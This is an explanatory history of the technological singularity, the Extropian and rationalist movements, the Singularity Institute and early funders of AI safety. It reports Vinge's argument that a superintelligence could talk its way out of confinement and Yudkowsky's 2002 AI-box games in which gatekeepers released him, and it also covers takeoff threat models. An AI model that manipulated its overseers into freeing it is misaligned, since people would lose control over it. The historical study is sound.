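# Singularity enthusiasm in Silicon Valley and its effect on AI safety

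## What the singularity is, and how transhumanists took it up

The technological singularity is a predicted point at which technological change becomes too fast for people to foresee or steer. Most versions of the prediction assume that once computers can do the work of the people who design computers, human thinking will no longer limit the pace of progress. Mathematicians and science-fiction writers developed the idea between the 1950s and the 1990s. Transhumanists, who think people should use technology to overcome limits such as ageing, death and the capacity of the human mind, debated it on mailing lists in the 1990s, and from there it reached technology investors and company founders. Some of them funded the first research on AI safety, some started companies that now build advanced AI, and some now campaign against AI safety.

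### Three meanings of one word

The central argument comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The process in which AI systems build more capable successors with little human help is now called recursive self-improvement. An AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field is called a superintelligence.

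Good opened his paper by declaring that human survival depended on building the machine soon. He also wrote that it would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, thought Good had not followed his argument to its most disturbing consequences. He wrote that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) treated the arrival of greater-than-human minds as the essence of the singularity. John von Neumann had used the word "singularity" in the 1950s, but Vinge took him to mean ordinary progress. Vinge saw four routes to such minds: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up", very close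 links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He thought that after any of these, people could no longer predict what came next. Science-fiction writers who tried to work out in detail what technology would do had already begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future", he wrote, and it was getting nearer.

Vinge distinguished minds that merely run fast from minds of a higher kind. He suggested that a dog's mind running at enormous speed might live for a thousand years without reaching a human insight. Yet he argued that speed alone would defeat most plans for confining a superintelligence, because one that thought a million times faster than its keepers would have years to devise advice that happened to set it free. He expected the singularity between 2005 and 2030 and counted human extinction among the possible outcomes. If he was wrong, he wrote, hardware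 progress would level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the increasingly complex work of design.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil used the word for something more gradual. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Six Epochs*, the first chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, defined the singularity as a future period in which change is so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. He argued from history that progress compounds because each generation of tools helps people make the next. He estimated that the rate of technical innovation doubles every decade and the power of information technology doubles about every year. Ten doublings in a century multiply the yearly rate of innovation by 1,024, and on that basis Kurzweil expected the twenty-first century to bring some 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000.

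His evidence includes fifteen lists of milestones, from the origin of life to the World Wide Web. When he plots the gaps between milestones on logarithmic scales, the points fall near a straight line. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who compile such lists know recent history better and divide it more finely, so the milestones would cluster near the present even if the pace of change had been steady.

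Kurzweil's tone also differs from Vinge's. Kurzweil expected people to merge with their machines, and he presented the singularity, which he dated to 2045, as the culmination of human improvement. His chapter quotes Good's passage on the ultraintelligent machine but stops just before Good's condition that the machine be docile.

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, tried to separate these ideas in *Three Major Singularity Schools*, and found a modest claim and a strong claim in each. The modest claims support one another: change feeds on itself, smarter minds will make the future very strange, and smarter minds can make still smarter ones. The strong claims contradict one another. In the strong version of Kurzweil's view, technology follows curves so smooth that a forecaster can date inventions in advance. In the strong version of Vinge's, nobody can forecast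 anything after superhuman minds arrive, just as nobody can predict the chess computer Deep Blue's moves without playing at its level. In the strong version of Good's, each improvement in intelligence triggers more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and progress jumps from the speed of neurons to the speed of transistors.

Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, shows how the three ideas conflict. Suppose a forecaster extends it to 2099 and also expects smarter-than-human AI well before then. The forecast contradicts Vinge because it predicts what happens after such AI arrives, which he thought people could not do. It also contradicts Good, because human engineers set the pace of Moore's law and would no longer be doing the work. Yudkowsky complained that writers mash the three ideas into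 "Singularity paste", leaving newspaper readers with only a vague story about nerds and the end of the world.

The Deep Blue comparison does not establish the strong version of Vinge's claim, that superhuman minds would be wholly unpredictable. A player who cannot predict Deep Blue's individual moves can still predict that it will beat him. Most early arguments about AI risk depend on limited forecasts of this kind, about who will win rather than how. If superhuman minds were wholly unpredictable, there would be little point in studying their safety beforehand.

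The difference between Good and Kurzweil matters in practice because it affects how much warning people would get. Researchers call the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence "takeoff", and call it fast if it lasts days to months and slow if it lasts years to decades. A slow takeoff leaves time to notice and repair mistakes, but a fast one may not, which is why so much of the early work on AI safety started from Good's account.

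### When growth runs away

Simple mathematics shows how an explosion differs from ordinary rapid growth. Let *x* be the capability of the AI systems that do AI research, starting at 1, and let *t* be time in any convenient unit.

If capability grows at a rate proportional to itself, d*x*/d*t* = *x*, the solution is the exponential *x* = e^*t*, which becomes enormous but is finite at every moment. If the rate is instead proportional to the square of capability, d*x*/d*t* = *x*², then dividing by *x*² and integrating from *x* = 1 gives 1 − 1/*x* = *t*, so *x* = 1/(1 − *t*).

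| Time *t* | *x*, if growth is proportional to *x* | *x*, if growth is proportional to *x*² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 1 | 2.72 | no finite value |

The doubling times explain the difference. On the exponential curve, every doubling takes about 0.69 units of time. On the other curve, the first doubling takes 0.5 units and each one after that takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings take a total of 1 unit. Mathematicians call the point where the curve has no finite value a singularity.

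The roboticist Hans Moravec derived the second curve from a simple model of computer progress in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999). He assumed that each added unit of knowledge multiplies computer speed by a fixed factor. If people add knowledge at a steady rate, speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. He then supposed that computers do the research and add knowledge at a rate proportional to their speed, so speed increases at a rate proportional to its own square. Moravec's later note, *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), covers exponents between 1 and 2. Any exponent above 1 produces a singularity, and an exponent closer to 1 only delays it. With an exponent of 1.1, the singularity comes at *t* = 10.

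The main assumption is therefore the exponent, which describes the returns to intelligence. If growth follows the square, a system twice as capable makes four times as much progress in a month. This requires the system's ability to find improvements to grow faster than the difficulty of finding them. It also requires that research not wait long for experiments, chip factories or electricity, which don't speed up just because the researcher is smarter.

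With diminishing returns, growth can continue forever without running away. Suppose progress is proportional to the square root of *x*, so that a system four times as capable works only twice as fast. Then *x* = (1 + *t*/2)², which is 36 at *t* = 10, when the plain exponential has passed 22,000. Yudkowsky's chain reaction has a similar threshold. If each improvement leads on average to 0.9 others, the first leads to an average of nine more in total, and the process dies out. At 1.1, it may continue until it meets some outside limit.

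Transhumanists saw the problem early. In November 1999 the programmer Hal Finney objected on their main mailing list that knowledge could not keep growing in proportion to computing power. He wrote that "diminishing returns will kick in" and that coordinating ever more computers and people would waste part of the gain. Hanson (1999) quoted the message in a reply, *Re: Hans Moravec*.

The equation also has to fail somewhere before *t* = 1, because no physical quantity becomes infinite. Kurzweil was explicit that his growth rates stay finite and only look like a rupture to unenhanced humans. The square law can show that growth might become very fast before some limit stops it, but not where that limit lies, and there is no agreed unit for measuring *x*. Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, later restated the problem as a question about the growth rate of "cognitive reinvestment",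 intelligence used to make more intelligence, and called it an open problem.

Forethought's more recent *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes three feedback loops instead of one, since AI may improve AI software, chip technology, and chip production. The software loop has the shortest delays because a developer can train a new model far sooner than a manufacturer can build a factory. If software alone can't sustain acceleration, software and chip technology together might, or all three loops combined. The exponent is then something to measure for each loop, and an explosion could be much slower than the one Good's readers usually picture.

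### The transhumanists of the 1990s

Good's argument is neutral about what anyone should want from a superintelligence, but transhumanists supplied a purpose. In *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, Bostrom (2005), a philosopher who helped organise the movement, traces its outlook to the Enlightenment. Condorcet asked whether medicine might extend life without a fixed limit, and Benjamin Franklin wished somebody could preserve him in a cask of Madeira and wake him a century later. In 1957 the biologist Julian Huxley used the word "transhumanism" for humanity's effort to transcend itself. Through the 1970s and 1980s, separate groups pursued life extension, space settlement and cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope that later medicine can revive them), with little contact between them.

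The Extropians brought many of these people together. Max More, who had studied at Oxford and moved to California, and his friend Tom Morrow started the magazine *Extropy* in 1988. They meant the word as a metaphorical opposite of entropy. According to *The Extropian Creed*, an essay on the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's website, the first issue ran to 50 copies, and the mailing list followed in 1991. More and Morrow founded the Extropy Institute in 1992 and held its first conference in 1994 in Sunnyvale, in Silicon Valley. Moravec gave the keynote, on how robots would inevitably supersede humans. *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, recounts how the journalist Ed Regis attended and made the group much more visible with his 1994 report in *Wired*.

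The institute was still tiny. McClellan (1995), in *The Tomorrow People*, a cover story for the British newspaper *The Observer*, counted about 360 paid-up members and another 500 people on the mailing list. He found that it was just scraping by and was run from an office in More's apartment. The mailing list mattered more than the membership. Bostrom remembers its quality as very uneven, but thinks its best discussions of future technology were well ahead of anything in print. Finney and the economist Robin Hanson were among the regulars.

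The transhumanists wanted to stop ageing, and those who feared they might die too soon signed up for cryonics. In *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, Krieger, Forste and colleagues pass on a table by the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle. It shows that you live if you sign up and the method works, and die in the other three cases, so all you can lose by signing up is money. The reasoning resembles Pascal's wager, and it works only for people who think the chance of revival is worth the fee.

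Uploading, the transfer of a mind to a computer, would go further. In Bostrom's description, a machine scans a particular brain in enough detail, perhaps in thin slices under powerful microscopes. Researchers use the scan to reconstruct the network of neurons, then combine it with computer models of how each type of neuron behaves. A powerful computer runs the resulting model, and if the procedure succeeds, the person's memory and personality continue as software. Krieger and colleagues preferred a gradual version, in which tiny computers replace the neurons one at a time so that consciousness is never interrupted. Transhumanists disagreed about whether the upload would be the same person. Enhancement covered nearer-term prospects, from drugs for memory and mood to implants and genetic engineering.

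Their politics were libertarian. More's original principles included "spontaneous order", the idea that markets create order by themselves and the state gets in the way, which he took from the economist Friedrich Hayek and the novelist Ayn Rand. When McClellan asked about pollution, More proposed private ownership of the oceans and the air, so that polluters would have to pay someone. He expected the benefits of new technology to trickle down to everyone in time. More (1998) later softened the doctrine in *The Extropian Principles, v. 3.0*, replacing spontaneous order with "open society", which allows for many kinds of social arrangement but still rejects central control by experts. In the same document, he favours careful development of powerful technologies and, in the same sentence, refuses to "stifle evolutionary advancement", but he does not explain what to do when those two aims conflict.

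A self-improving machine fitted these hopes well. Reversing ageing, repairing frozen tissue and scanning a brain neuron by neuron are all research problems, and human researchers were making slow progress on them. More was thirty in 1995 and could expect to live about another fifty years. A machine that could out-think human scientists might solve these problems within that time. Vinge wrote that developments people had expected in "a million years", if ever, would probably come within the next century, and he listed immortality among the things a good singularity could bring. Kurzweil imagined a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and a thousand times faster, for whom a year would be like a millennium. Anyone who believed this had reason to build the intelligent machine first and use it to solve the other problems. The plan also needed no government programme,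 which suited libertarians.

It is less clear how many Extropians drew that conclusion. More's 1998 principles name fifteen technologies that would speed up the coming transformation, and artificial intelligence is tenth, after virtual reality and faster communications. The Extropians' own list of frequently asked questions defined the singularity as the moment when progress is fastest, before physical limits slow it down. That definition hardly suggests a machine taking over the work, and Yudkowsky dismissed it as a definition without an argument. Bostrom reports that transhumanists were divided, with some thinking a singularity likely and others expecting no sudden change from AI. He adds that their programme does not depend on superintelligence. Only part of the movement believed that AI was the shortest route to everything else. Yudkowsky held this belief in an especially pure form. *From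 Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) describes how the Singularity Institute set out in 2000 to build safe advanced AI because of the enormous good it could do.

Some transhumanists worried about the movement's respectability. In 1998 Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association to open transhumanism to people across the political spectrum and to free it from what critics saw as cultishness. By 2005 the association had about 3,000 members in more than 100 countries.

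### Later movements and fields

Several groups that took shape after the Extropians share some of their members and ideas, and outsiders often confuse them.

The rationalist community is the network around LessWrong, a website that Yudkowsky started in 2009. Its members try to reason better by studying common errors of judgement and putting probabilities on their beliefs. Many worry a great deal about AI.

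Effective altruism is a movement to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Its early members mostly compared charities, for instance by estimating how many lives a given sum spent on malaria nets would save. Many later turned to existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, and the movement became one of the main sources of money for AI safety.

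Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. Its defenders argue that if a vast number of people may yet live, even a small reduction in the chance of extinction could outweigh large benefits to people alive now. Many effective altruists reject longtermism.

Here, "AI safety" means the research and policy field that grew up around preventing severe or catastrophic harm from advanced AI. Alignment is the part of that field that works on making AI systems pursue what their makers or users intend. Burden and colleagues use the narrower term "AI existential safety" for work on risks at least as morally grave as human extinction.

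AI ethics is the research field centred on present harms of AI, such as discrimination, surveillance and exploitation. Its researchers study, for example, whether a hiring program marks down women, or what companies pay the workers who label training data. Timnit Gebru, a leading figure in the field, and the philosopher Émile Torres group transhumanism, longtermism and five related outlooks under the acronym TESCREAL, which they coined.

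## How the idea passed from mailing lists to investors and founders

### The search for a rich backer

In November 1996 someone on the Extropians' mailing list posted part of a *Fortune* profile of Marc Andreessen under the title *MEDIA*. Andreessen had co-founded the web browser company Netscape and later became a leading venture capitalist. In the excerpt, he talked about nanotechnology, or building things atom by atom, and said "there's no reason death should happen". List members began to discuss how to recruit him. In *Recruit Marc Andreessen*, Hind (1996) asked whether anyone had his email address and whether he read his email.

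Yudkowsky, who was seventeen, complained that nobody was doing anything and wrote a letter himself. The copy he posted, *Nanotechnology* (1996), names no recipient, but it quotes Andreessen's answers from the interview. It explains the singularity in six lines. Computers double in power every eighteen months. Once computers do the research, they double every eighteen months of their own subjective time. Each doubling then takes half as long as the one before, as on Moravec's curve, and the infinite series adds up to three years. Yudkowsky put the human brain at 10^17 operations a second and the computers of 1996 at 10^12. Closing that gap would take about seventeen doublings, or twenty-five years, and the three years after that would put the singularity at about 2025. He warned that human history would end in less than thirty years, then admitted that the arguments as he had given them were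 "totally implausible".

Two days later, in *Plan in Advance* (1996), Yudkowsky discussed funding. Another Extropian had suggested raising money at Star Trek conventions. Yudkowsky thought that relying on small donations from fans risked creating a cult, and that the money should come from venture capital or from one rich person, perhaps "that Netscape guy, Andersson or something". He wanted action plans ready for every budget from $100,000 to $10 billion. These messages show only that the Extropians were already looking for a patron in 1996.

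Academics were easier to reach. When Hanson organised an online debate on Vinge's idea in 1998, he invited I. J. Good, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and Hal Varian, who later became Google's chief economist. Hanson's *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* lists all the invitees.

Yudkowsky started the Singularitarian mailing list in April 1999 because he thought the Extropians talked too much about the remote future and had no resources to do anything about it. In the announcement, *LIST* (1999), he made attracting "Internet tycoons or science-fiction authors or AI researchers" the list's first priority. He vetted applicants, but wrote that he would admit any millionaire who was mildly interested, because the movement had more brains than money. He hoped the enthusiasts would learn practicality from the tycoons and pass on their own dedication.

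He also banned discussion of ethics and of whether a given future was desirable in principle. People who wanted to debate those questions could return to the Extropians list. On his list, the singularity went from a subject of debate to a project whose goal the members had already agreed on. At least one business, the distributed-computing company Vastmind, came out of the two lists. Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology nonprofit, reported the company's founding on its news site.

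*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) proposed that programmers around the world build an open-source AI architecture. Companies would adopt it because it made software cheaper to write, and they would contribute improvements until somebody could build a "seed AI", a program less intelligent than a person but able to redesign itself. Yudkowsky set the target at 2010 and preferred 2005, because he expected nanotechnological weapons to be able to kill everyone soon afterwards. He wanted Internet tycoons and programmers to hear the full message, readers of *Wired* to hear a milder one, and politicians preferably to hear nothing. He expected Silicon Valley millionaires to become the main source of funds in the long run. He also wanted supporters to oppose any attempt to regulate AI and, if that failed, to evade the rules, moving the work to Australia or China if necessary.

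But Yudkowsky could not control what people meant by "singularity". In December 1999 the programmers' magazine *Dr. Dobb's Journal* explained it as the rapid pace of technological change, so the version spreading to programmers was already closer to Kurzweil's than to Good's. Yudkowsky wrote to the editor that this was not the historical meaning.

Yudkowsky's next list, SL4, opened in February 2000. The name stands for "Shock Level Four", the top of a scale he had made up to rank how strange a future a person could calmly consider. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST* (2002) he called it a "topic focus" list where moderators kept the conversation on advanced subjects. The list also dealt with the dangers of superintelligence. In 2002 Yudkowsky tested Vinge's argument that a superintelligence could talk its way out of confinement. He played the AI in a text conversation, another person played the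 gatekeeper, and in both of that year's experiments the gatekeeper let him out. The experiments are weak evidence about machines, since the gatekeepers came from his own circle and he kept the conversations secret.

### The Singularity Institute and Yudkowsky's change of mind

Yudkowsky had met Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur, on the Extropians' mailing list. In July 2000 the two of them and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Atlanta. Its stated purpose in tax filings was to "create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The founders soon dropped the open-source plan and decided that a small private team could build the seed AI. The institute gained tax-exempt status in 2001. In its announcement, which appears in Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute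 receives tax-exempt status*, its long-term purpose was "to directly implement the Singularity".

"Friendly" meant benevolent by design. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a long technical document by Yudkowsky from 2001, described how to build such an AI and how its psychology might differ from a human's. So safety was part of the institute's work almost from the start. But Yudkowsky did not yet think that leaving it out would be fatal, because of an argument he had accepted as a teenager.

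He reconstructed it in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008). Suppose there is some probability *p* that life has a meaning. If it has none, every outcome is worth the same, so building a superintelligence is no better or worse than anything else. If it has one, people have failed to find it in 2,500 years of philosophy, and a superintelligence could. Write *B* for the value of building the machine if life has meaning, and *W* for the value of waiting. The expected advantage of building is

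*p*(*B* − *W*) + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*(*B* − *W*).

The sign of the result doesn't depend on *p*, so the doubter's case doesn't affect the conclusion, and if *B* is larger than *W* one should build as fast as possible. The young Yudkowsky answered the objection that the machine might kill everyone by saying that it would do so only if that were the right thing to do, or if nothing were right.

The algebra is correct, but it is a mistake to take for granted that *B* is larger than *W*. That requires a machine that discovers what is right and then feels bound to do it. Yudkowsky later said he had thought of "should" as a force that would compel any mind that understood it, and had assumed that whatever compelled an arbitrary mind was also what people mean by "right".

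In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), Yudkowsky says he changed his mind while trying to write a science-fiction story. The plot involved a physical device that made a chosen outcome happen without thinking about it. He already had two examples of processes that produce unlikely results, human intelligence and natural selection, and the device made him see what all three had in common. Each is an optimisation process, which squeezes the future into a narrow part of what is possible. An AI of this kind needs a model that links actions to outcomes and a function that ranks the outcomes. Nothing in it searches for the true morality, and if the ranking is replaced, the same machinery will steer towards a different outcome just as competently.

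He then looked back at his 1997 design and concluded that it would have killed everyone. As far as the design was coherent, it would have turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run. The argument shows only that intelligence alone won't give a superintelligence a good goal, not that its goal would be harmful, but that was enough to remove his reason for hurrying.

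Yudkowsky dates the full realisation to late 2002, but he wrote these accounts six years later and says he is unsure about the order of events and can't bear to reread his old writing. A reader who knew him at the time remembered most of the change happening about a year earlier. The timeline spreads the change over 2000 to 2003, and the evidence probably doesn't allow a more exact date.

Eliezer Yudkowsky gave up his target dates, his belief that the future would look after itself once a superintelligence existed, and his claim that he was ready to write code. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he recalls that the last was the hardest to give up, because people in his field respected those who had code or at least a start-up, and had no category for someone who meant to build a general AI but was still working out how. In 2003, the Singularity Institute cancelled Flare, the programming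 language it had been developing for AI.

Yudkowsky kept nearly all his other views. He still expected an intelligence explosion, thought its outcome would decide everything that came after, and intended his own side to build the machine. From 2007, the institute's mission was to develop "safe, stable, and self-modifying" general AI. In 2008 it helped start OpenCog, an open-source project to build general AI under Ben Goertzel, then the institute's director of research. That project looks much like the plan of 2000. Yudkowsky, who had once proposed evading any law against advanced AI, did not campaign publicly to halt it until 2023.

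Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, objected to the new position in a comment under Yudkowsky's 2008 essay. He argued that anyone who tried to solve friendliness without a concrete AI design would probably miss important things. He also argued that solving it this way would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so the careful team would lose the race. Another commenter replied that there is no point in being the first to reach a disaster. Both arguments have some merit, and people who start AI companies in the name of safety still have to choose between them.

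### The Singularity Summits

The institute had little public presence before 2004, when it appointed Tyler Emerson as executive director. His first bulletin, the Singularity Institute's *The SIAI Voice* (2004), announced a website called "3 Laws Unsafe", timed for the release of the film *I, Robot*. In his plan of 2000, Yudkowsky had hoped that television would ignore the subject, but the institute was now using a Hollywood film to warn people that Isaac Asimov's rules for robots would not keep them safe.

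The Singularity Institute moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005. Within about a year, Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, had become a donor and adviser. In May 2006 the institute held the first Singularity Summit at Stanford University. Ray Kurzweil, Thiel and Eliezer Yudkowsky started the conference, and the institute ran it every year until 2012.

| Date | Place | Some of the speakers |
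|---|---|---|
| May 2006 | Stanford | Kurzweil, Thiel, Bostrom, More, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter |
| September 2007 | San Francisco | Peter Norvig of Google, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, the venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson |
| October 2008 | San Jose | Vinge, Justin Rattner of Intel, the science journalist John Horgan |
| October 2009 | New York | Hanson, Thiel, the philosopher David Chalmers |
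| August 2010 | San Francisco | Legg, Demis Hassabis, the professional debunker James Randi |
| October 2011 | New York | Thiel, the Skype co-creator Jaan Tallinn, David Ferrucci of IBM |
| October 2012 | San Francisco | Kurzweil, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Steven Pinker, Christopher Olah |

Reporters treated the event as a curiosity that serious people attended. The *San Francisco Chronicle* called the first Summit a coming-out party for transhumanism in the Bay Area. The Associated Press covered the second under the headline "What will happen when machines outthink us?" A technology news site covering the third reported that Intel's Rattner said the machines would get us in the end.

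The organisers also invited critics. Horgan (2025), in *The Singularity Cult*, remembers being the "token skeptic" of 2008, when he debated Kurzweil in front of hundreds of believers. Kurzweil showed charts of accelerating technology. Horgan replied that medicine had made little headway against cancer or schizophrenia, and that nobody knew how brains produce minds. His reply is fair against the claim that all technology is speeding up, but weaker against Good's argument, which doesn't depend on how fast human researchers work before a machine takes over from them.

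At the same events, therefore, Kurzweil told audiences that a wonderful future was arriving on schedule, and Yudkowsky told them that this future would kill them unless somebody solved a hard problem first. The speaker lists are better evidence of whom the institute could attract than of whom it convinced. Still, some of the contacts mattered. Hassabis and Legg met Thiel while they were founding DeepMind in 2010, and he became an early investor. Olah later co-founded Anthropic.

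In December 2012 Singularity University bought the Summit, and the institute took its present name the following month. Some supporters quoted in the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* were glad that the institute's staff could now concentrate on research, while others feared that the conference would focus less on the long term under its new owner.

### Kurzweil's business audience and Yudkowsky's readers

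Kurzweil had been reaching people outside the mailing lists for years. In 2001 he opened a website where an animated hostess named Ramona answered visitors' questions about the singularity. At a nanotechnology conference shortly before the site opened, a graduate student told him that his message was the most hideous in human history, and most of the audience giggled.

Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* became a *New York Times* bestseller in 2005. One chapter is titled "Ich bin ein Singularitarian", but Kurzweil used the word loosely. LessWrong's *Singularitarianism* explains that Yudkowsky had used it for activists with a set of principles who worked to create a singularity that would benefit all of humanity. In Kurzweil's sense, readers could be Singularitarians by understanding a trend. According to *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (Pueyo, 2018),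 he also told them that an open free-market system gave the best chance of keeping AI in line with human interests. Business readers could accept this much more easily than Yudkowsky's message because it did not require companies to change what they were doing.

In 2008 Kurzweil and Peter Diamandis, the entrepreneur behind the X Prize, started Singularity University. Pueyo, an ecologist and critic of economic growth, lists its corporate founders as Genentech, Autodesk, Google, Cisco, Nokia, ePlanet Capital and Kauffman. It taught "exponential technologies", including AI, biotechnology and nanotechnology, to start-ups and established firms, some of them outside the technology industry, such as Coca-Cola. Pueyo interprets the university as an attempt to make the singularity come sooner. That may describe Kurzweil's intention, but a company could pay for a course on new technology without believing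 that a singularity was near, and by this stage the word could mean little more than fast innovation.

Google made Kurzweil a director of engineering in 2012. Its managers may not have shared his forecasts, but holding them publicly did not keep him from a senior post at one of the world's most important AI companies.

Yudkowsky sought a smaller audience, and did so less directly. In April 2003 he told SL4 that the institute needed bright programmers and that he planned to attract them with a book on rationality. The book began as blog posts. Hanson launched the blog *Overcoming Bias* in November 2006, and Yudkowsky wrote there almost daily about probability, self-deception and how intelligent people go wrong, with AI among his examples. In February 2009 he set up LessWrong as a community site, and by April he had finished the series, which readers call the Sequences.

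This reversed the order in which people met the idea. Extropians began with the marvellous future, whereas a LessWrong reader might spend months learning about reasoning before reaching the claim that AI could kill everyone. By then, the reader would have learned to distrust the feeling that a conclusion is too strange to be true. Critics may see this as indoctrination and admirers as education, but it worked as recruitment. Many of the institute's visiting fellows had first heard of it through LessWrong, and at least four of its major donors in 2013 had first heard of it through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel that Yudkowsky published online in instalments from 2010.

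LessWrong also drew people from older mailing lists. In *everything-list and the Singularity*, the founder of a list about parallel universes told its members that he now spent most of his online discussion time on LessWrong. He mentioned that Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford sponsored the site. This gave LessWrong a link to a university, which the Extropians had never had.

### Why investors were receptive

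Sympathetic observers say that the ideas were good and that rich people adopted them later. A co-founder of the Extropy Institute, evidently More, describes its origins in the newsletter of Roots of Progress, an organisation that promotes technological progress. He recalls that two graduate students with no money started the institute, before Silicon Valley "gave millions to organizations that grew out of our movement". He points out that much of what is now considered prophetic was on the mailing list in the early 1990s, and that its members went on to do practical work in cryonics, economics and digital money.

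Horgan thinks the attraction was cruder. Drawing on the astrophysicist Adam Becker's book *More Everything Forever*, he describes the singularity as an outgrowth of technology-driven capitalism. In his account, men who already have money and power want more intelligence, more territory and more life, and there is little point in making billions if they still grow old and die. He argues that effective altruism lets them present this appetite as concern for future generations. Pueyo adds a political reason, which is that people who discuss superintelligence mostly treat its dangers as a technical problem of giving a machine the right goals, so they never have to question the economic system in which companies build it.

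The Andreessen episode fits parts of both accounts. He told *Fortune* that death was unnecessary while the Extropians were still wondering how to reach him, so they are very unlikely to have given him the idea. He had been reading the same kind of science fiction as they had. This suggests that the lists reached people who were already inclined to agree at least as often as they converted anyone. The episode also supports Horgan on the appeal of living forever, though this is only one interview and motives are hard to establish from outside.

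The idea's appeal to investors and founders also has more ordinary explanations. People who had made fortunes from computing had watched Moore's law hold for decades, so an argument that began with exponential growth would have matched their experience. Venture capitalists make their living from bets that usually fail and occasionally return a thousandfold, so they won't dismiss a proposal merely because it will probably fail.

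Anybody who took the intelligence explosion seriously enough to invest in it also had a reason to worry about it, because the power that would make such a machine valuable would also make a mistake in its goals fatal. This helps explain why some of these investors also paid for warnings. Greed and fear of death do not easily explain that funding, since a person who only wanted to live forever could have funded research on ageing instead of Yudkowsky.

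## Who has paid for AI safety research, and on what beliefs

A donor judges how likely an AI catastrophe is and whether research could make it less likely, then picks a person or organisation whose work fits that judgement. Recipients of general support choose their own projects, while earmarked support pays for a single project. Most of the money goes on salaries either way, so the donor also decides, in effect, who can leave another job to work on the problem full time.

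In early 2011, the Singularity Institute relied heavily on one donor, Peter Thiel. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, interviewed the institute's staff that February. According to his notes (Karnofsky, 2011), the institute had raised between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from Thiel. It paid Yudkowsky about $80,000 a year, its president $60,000, its chief operating officer $50,000 and the researcher Anna Salamon $36,000. These were all the full-time staff, and Thiel's gift alone would have covered their combined salaries of about $226,000. Visiting fellows got room and board, and some also got $1,500 a month.

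### The Atkinses and Thiel

The institute's first backers were its co-founders Brian and Sabine Atkins, who shared Yudkowsky's aim of building a Friendly AI. At that stage the institute did little more than pay him to work on it. *SIAI—An Examination* (2011), a prospective donor's study of the institute's tax filings, found that Yudkowsky was paid through research grants from 2002 to 2005. At the end of 2004 the institute had about $32,000 in the bank. The Atkinses do not appear on the institute's later donor list, which names only people who wished to be recognised, so the total they gave cannot be taken from it.

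Thiel's donations changed the scale of the Singularity Institute's funding. From December 2005 to February 2006 he matched other people's donations up to $100,000, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. In 2007 he gave $125,000. Together, he, Robert Zahra and Brian Cartmell gave $323,000 that year, most of the institute's donations. Boing Boing's *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* (2007) reported that he also backed a $400,000 matching challenge for the institute's research in May 2007. A would-be donor who had expected many small gifts from futurism enthusiasts was surprised to find a handful of large ones.

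MIRI's *Top Contributors* list, last updated in April 2026, puts the Thiel Foundation's total at $1,627,000. The gifts with known dates come to $875,000 at most, so about half of the total can't be assigned to a year. The 2021 version of the list put the foundation among past donors, a category for those who had given less than $500 since the start of 2015. Thiel had therefore stopped giving before most of the other large donors began.

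It is harder to tell what Thiel thought he was funding. In 2010 he offered to match donations to eight futurist groups, up to $1,000 per group for each guest at a fundraising event. Foresight Institute, one of the eight, lists the others, which included the Singularity Institute, the Seasteading Institute (for floating settlements) and the SENS Foundation (for research on ageing). Fortune (2014) said he crafted his gifts to make a point, and mentioned $350,000 from his foundation to a start-up that grew leather from animal cells. Karnofsky, who had watched Thiel speak at Singularity Summits, thought that Thiel wanted faster innovation in general and probably disagreed with the Singularity Institute about the danger of AI. This evidence suggests that Thiel was funding an ambitious and neglected idea, which he could have done without sharing Yudkowsky's fear.

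### Tallinn and Musk

Jaan Tallinn of Skype did share it. The institute's staff told Karnofsky that Tallinn had spent several days looking around the Bay Area for somebody with a good rebuttal to its ideas, found nobody, and became a donor. In a phone conversation that Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) edited for publication, Tallinn put the probability "of us dying from an AGI disaster" in double digits. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do whatever a human mind can. He compared his position to that of a terminally ill patient, who looks for a cure without asking whether this is the ideal moment to start or whether the research will have profitable by-products.

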